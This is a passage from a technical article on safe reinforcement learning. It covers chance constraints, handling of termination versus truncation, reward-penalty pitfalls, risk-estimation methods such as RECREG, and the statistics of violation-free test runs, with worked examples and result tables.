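| Required safety δ | Reaches the port | Anchors for good | Hits the island or a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |
| 0.85 | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5% |

At δ = 0.65 the requirement has no effect, because the policy with the best chance of reaching port is already safe with probability 0.669. Above that level, each added point of safety lowers the chance of reaching port by a larger amount: about 1.5 percentage points between 0.669 and 0.85, and about 3.2 between 0.85 and 0.95. At δ = 0.95, the ship meets the requirement mainly by not making the trip.

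Omidi and colleagues also compared the switching policy with the stationary policy that the usual method produces from the same solution. The stationary policy met the requirement at all 12 thresholds, but it was often safer than necessary and reached the port less often.

| Required safety δ | Port, switching policy | Port, stationary policy | Safety, stationary policy | Relative gain from switching |
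|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6500 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0% |
| 0.6692 | 0.6690 | 0.6204 | 0.7122 | 7.83% |
| 0.7614 | 0.5553 | 0.5115 | 0.7898 | 8.57% |
| 0.8750 | 0.3402 | 0.3402 | 0.8750 | 0% |
| 0.9322 | 0.1600 | 0.1380 | 0.9375 | 15.96% |
| 0.9500 | 0.0829 | 0.0829 | 0.9500 | 0% |

The stationary policy is more cautious because its recipe makes it anchor every time it reaches a position where the solution calls for anchoring in only a fraction of the runs that pass through. The switching policy can sometimes anchor there and sometimes sail on. Where the two policies perform equally well, either a stationary policy already meets the safety requirement exactly or the requirement has no effect.

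The largest relative gain, 15.96 percent, is only 2.2 percentage points because few ships arrive under either policy at that threshold. The largest absolute gain is 4.9 points, at δ = 0.6692. These figures may overstate the benefit of memory, because Omidi and colleagues didn't search for the best stationary policy, which might have ships anchor at better positions. The difference is larger in another of their examples, with six states and δ = 0.85, where the switching policy reaches the goal with probability 0.537, compared with 0.383 for the stationary policy from the usual method.

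## How is the construction used when the model must be learned?

In reinforcement learning, the controller doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it learns by trying actions in the real system or a simulator and recording what happens. With no model to edit, the designer can instead stop each training run, or episode, at the first violation and start a new one. If the learner counts nothing after the stop, the violation is absorbing.

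### Ending the episode at a violation

Many learning methods keep an estimate V(x) of the future reward from each state x and correct it after every step. When the system earns a reward r and moves from x to y, the learner shifts V(x) a little toward the target

r + γ · V(y).

Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. If y is a violation, the target is r alone, because the modified model gives no reward after a violation. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls such an ending "termination" and equates it with entering an absorbing state with zero reward. If each admissible step gives a reward of 1, the discounted safety score is the correct V(x) multiplied by 1 − γ.

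### When the clock runs out

Episodes also end because training time is limited. The software may reset the robot after 100 steps even if it is standing safely at the wall. *Gymnasium* calls this "truncation". The run could have continued, so the target should still include γ · V(y). *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, makes the same distinction. It also needs the value of the final state as a separate input, because the next state in the stored data belongs to a new episode.

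Treating a time limit as a termination can make a completely safe state look dangerous. Suppose the robot starts at the wall, γ is 0.99 and each episode lasts 100 steps. The correct value is 100, which gives a safety score of 1. But if the learner treats the time limit as a termination, one transition in a hundred seems to end all reward. The learner then solves V = 1 + 0.99 · 0.99 · V and gets a value of about 50, which gives a score of 0.50. A system with a 1 percent chance of a violation at every step has the same score.

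If the learner estimates the violation probability instead, the same mistake makes a dangerous system look safer than it is. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure per step fails in 9.5 percent of 100-step episodes. A learner that assumes no risk beyond the time limit will settle on a violation probability of 0.095, even though the machine is certain to fail eventually.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes bootstrapping at time limits and tests it on simulated robots, some in runs of up to a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often.

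Some tasks, such as a race with a set number of laps, do end at a fixed time. The end is then a true termination, and the state should include the time or distance left because the best action can depend on it.

### The incentive to crash

Ending an episode punishes a violation only if the lost future rewards would have been positive. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 at each step, to make it hurry, and the goal is ten steps away. Reaching the goal gives a total reward of −10, but driving off the roof at the first step gives −1, so the best policy is to drive off the roof immediately.

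With a crash penalty P, crashing at once earns −1 − P, so P must be more than 9. If the goal is 100 steps away, P must be more than 99. Discounting limits how large P must be. With γ = 0.99, driving around forever earns −100, so any penalty above 99 removes the incentive to crash on purpose.

The robot may still take risks to save time. Suppose a shortcut takes five steps instead of ten but ends in a crash with probability q. Without discounting, the shortcut is better whenever q times the penalty P is less than 5. With P = 100, the robot accepts a crash risk of up to 5 percent. Limiting this risk to 0.1 percent requires a penalty of 5,000, or 50,000 if the shortcut saves fifty steps.

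Mestres and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a simulated humanoid to squat. A standard learning algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty had the right weight. But that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In their drone experiment, raising the penalties made the standard algorithm's training unstable.

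Another remedy is to make all rewards nonnegative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot to cross obstacles, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replaces negative totals with zero. But if reaching the goal also ends the episode, such a bonus can reward the robot for not arriving. If the robot in the example gets an extra 2 per step, it earns 10 for driving straight to the goal and more for wandering safely. The designer would have to keep giving the robot the bonus after it arrives, or add a large enough reward for arriving.

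### Violations that only sometimes end the reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, give each violation a probability of ending all future reward, and test the method on a real four-legged robot. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to a spacecraft that must catch a tumbling object. The probability grows with the size of the violation, and can reach 1 for "hard" constraints but stays lower for "soft" ones so that the learner can recover from mistakes.

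The result matches the safety probability only if every violation is certain to end the reward. In the earlier example, the learner can get from the roof to the terrace by driving across the lower roof, which always violates the constraint for one step, or by using the hoist, which works with probability 0.9. If a violating step ends the reward with probability only 0.05, the learner keeps 95 percent of the long-run reward by driving and 90 percent by using the hoist, so it chooses the route that is certain to violate the constraint.

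In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with the more common one of adding up costs. They multiply later rewards by exp(−λG), where G is the total size of the violations so far and λ sets how severely violations count. They also show that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to adding a bonus for surviving until a random stop, which explains why *SoloParkour*'s bonus encourages safety.

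A policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still fail severely in rare episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its cost in those ten episodes is four times the limit.

The choice of λ determines whether a more likely short failure or a less likely long one lowers the score more. In the earlier example, one policy has a 0.1 probability of one violating step and the other has a 0.01 probability of fifty. If G is the undiscounted number of violating steps, the average of exp(−λG) falls below 1 by 0.1 · (1 − exp(−λ)) for the first policy and 0.01 · (1 − exp(−50λ)) for the second. For λ below about 0.105, the first policy scores higher, as it does when policies are compared by their expected number of violating steps.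 For larger λ, the second scores higher, consistent with its lower violation probability.

Milosevic and colleagues tested two versions on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with limits on total cost. Both greatly reduced violations compared with a learner that ignored costs. The version that best balanced reward and violations overall lets the simulation continue after a violation but gives less credit for later rewards. On a task in which a car must press buttons, a fixed-λ variant of the other version either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward. Because the benchmark measures total cost, these results don't show which approach is most likely to complete an episode without a violation.

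### Learning the risk separately

The incentive to crash arises because a single number combines task rewards and danger. A learner can instead keep a separate estimate w(x) of the violation probability from state x. After a move to y, the target for w(x) is 1 if y is a violation and w(y) otherwise, with no discounting. Task rewards don't enter this estimate, so a deliberate crash has a risk of 1 no matter how much time it saves. The controller can then favor actions with high rewards among those whose risk is low enough.

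Geibel and Wysotzki took this approach in their 2005 paper, which has the example of the exploding chemical plant. Their algorithm combines the task value and the risk of entering an error state in a weighted sum, and adjusts the weight to find a policy that meets the risk limit.

In *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) learn the lowest achievable probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. To keep the system safe while it learns, they require each new policy to meet the risk limit from every starting state where the previous policy met it. If the estimates are exact, the set of safe starting states never shrinks.

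Huh and Yang's algorithm at first treats unvisited states as unsafe. The safest policy would avoid those states, so the algorithm would never collect data showing that some are harmless. Huh and Yang therefore explore with the riskiest policy that still meets the limit.

This pessimistic start works under the assumption that every run eventually reaches a terminal state, where the remaining risk is zero. It would fail at the wall on the roof, where any number satisfies the equation for the risk, so an initial guess of 1 would never change.

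### A backup policy that takes over

Goodall and Belardinelli start their risk estimates at zero in RECREG, their method for safety rules that an automaton can check. (Their proof says that the learning equation has only one solution. This is false for states like the wall, but starting at zero leads to the correct one.)

RECREG trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimize the violation probability. It makes violations absorbing and gives the backup policy a penalty of 1 per step after a violation. Discounting applies only to these penalties, not to the steps before the violation, so they sum to 1/(1 − γ) in every run with a violation, however late it comes. The expected total penalty is therefore proportional to the violation probability.

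When the task policy proposes an action, RECREG estimates the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the risk budget for that step, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

For a total risk of 0.05 over 100 steps, the simplest budget is 0.0005 per step. Over an infinite run, the budgets have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. The formula Goodall and Belardinelli suggest gives a budget of 0.03 at the first step and 0.000003 at the hundredth.

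To guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit, the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets must not exceed it. Their theorem requires only that each be within the limit separately, which isn't quite enough because the backup policy may take risks before the task policy first acts. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, the budget is 0.5 percent for each of ten steps, and every possible first action carries a 4 percent risk. RECREG rejects the task policy's first action, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. If the task policy then uses almost all of its budget at each of the other nine steps, the total risk is about 8 percent.

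Rejected actions get a value of zero, so that the task policy learns to stop proposing them. This requires rewards that are never negative, because otherwise a rejected action would look better than an allowed one, much as crashing looked better than driving to the goal. The paper's media streaming test breaks this condition because its only reward is a penalty of −1 for downloading quickly.

The table shows the average reward per episode, followed by the share of episodes without a violation, for three of the tests. In media streaming, a buffer must never run empty. In bridge crossing, an agent on a slippery grid must reach a goal without touching lava. In Mini Pacman, the agent must collect food without meeting a ghost. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are standard methods that limit the expected total cost.

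| Method | Media streaming (target 0.96) | Bridge crossing (target 0.95) | Mini Pacman (target 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | −0.02; 0.000 | 0.30; 0.368 | 0.99; 0.396 |
| CPO | −23.2; 0.957 | 0.00; 0.982 | 0.49; 0.973 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −25.0; 0.990 | 0.00; 0.959 | 0.98; 0.891 |
| RECREG, no model | −21.7; 0.961 | 1.00; 0.998 | 0.91; 0.894 |
| RECREG, estimated model | −22.9; 0.985 | 1.00; 0.998 | 0.06; 0.984 |
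| RECREG, known probabilities | −21.4; 0.951 | 1.00; 1.000 | 0.995; 0.997 |

In bridge crossing, the two methods that limit total cost met the safety target but never reached the goal, while RECREG almost always reached it. Mini Pacman, with 8,124 states, was much harder. Without a model, RECREG broke the safety rule in about 11 percent of episodes, although the target allowed 1 percent. With an estimated model, it was safer but rarely got the food. With known probabilities, it did well on both safety and getting the food, so the main difficulty seems to be estimating the risk.

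These figures come from the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. For another test, on a 15 × 15 grid, the results table gives a safety target of 0.99, but the appendix gives 0.975. RECREG without a model scored between 0.978 and 0.980 on the three rules, so it met the target only if 0.975 is the correct value.

The guarantees also assume that if an action's eventual risk is too high, its risk within a fixed number of steps, 20 in Mini Pacman, is also too high. This assumption can be wrong when a small risk never goes away. For example, a machine that fails with probability one in 100,000 per step has a 20-step risk of only 0.0002, which is within a budget of 0.0005, but it is certain to fail eventually.

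### Violations during training

Xiong and colleagues point out that a learner that starts with no knowledge can't avoid every violation, because it has to discover which actions are dangerous. Their algorithm treats every action as safe until it has evidence otherwise. They prove that its total violation grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, so training for four times as long about doubles the bound. If every unsafe state exceeds the cost threshold by a clear margin, the total stays nearly constant however long the training lasts.

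*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) keeps the risk of a violation in each training episode below a limit with high confidence. It assumes that every episode reaches either the goal or a forbidden state within a known time, and it starts from a safe baseline policy. A limit of 1 percent per episode still allows an average of ten violations in 1,000 episodes. If a single violation would be a disaster, the designer needs a simulator or enough prior knowledge to rule out dangerous actions.

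### How much clean test runs can show

After training, a designer can test the final policy and count the runs with a violation. If each run has violation probability p, then n independent runs have no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When none are observed, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/n.

| Upper bound on the violation probability | Clean runs needed |
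|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Many experiments use far fewer runs than the stricter bounds require. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses 100 test episodes by default and counts an episode as a violation if it breaks a constraint at any point. Even if no episode has a violation, the result is still compatible with a violation probability of almost 3 percent.

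The bound applies to a policy that the designer chose before the test. A policy with a true risk of 0.001 has a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 runs without a violation. If the designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. After choosing a policy this way, the designer should test it again on new runs. The test conditions also have to match the operating conditions, so violation-free runs in a simulator don't bound the risk of a real robot if the simulator leaves out some hazards.

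Estimating a risk precisely can take many more runs than showing that it is small. Goodall and Belardinelli use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to calculate how many simulated runs their method needs. The inequality requires about 1.8 million runs to guarantee an error of at most 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. For their smaller tests, they list 8,124 runs per check, enough to guarantee an error of at most about 0.015. The actual error is probably smaller when violations are rare.

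A test also covers only runs as long as those the designer tried. Mestres and colleagues train their humanoid and drone in ten-second episodes. Three thousand such episodes without a violation would take more than eight hours and bound the risk at about 0.1 percent per ten seconds. If that risk were the same in every ten-second period, the risk over an hour could still be 30 percent.

Finite runs alone, however many, cannot show that a system is likely to stay safe forever. On the original roof, a robot that starts on square 1 and always drives inward has almost certainly either fallen or reached the wall within ten steps. Ten-step tests therefore measure its lifetime risk almost exactly, but only because the brakes never slip at the wall. If they slipped there once in a thousand steps, the test results would be nearly the same, but the robot would be certain to fall eventually. To distinguish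 the two cases, the designer must know how the brakes behave or run much longer tests at the wall.
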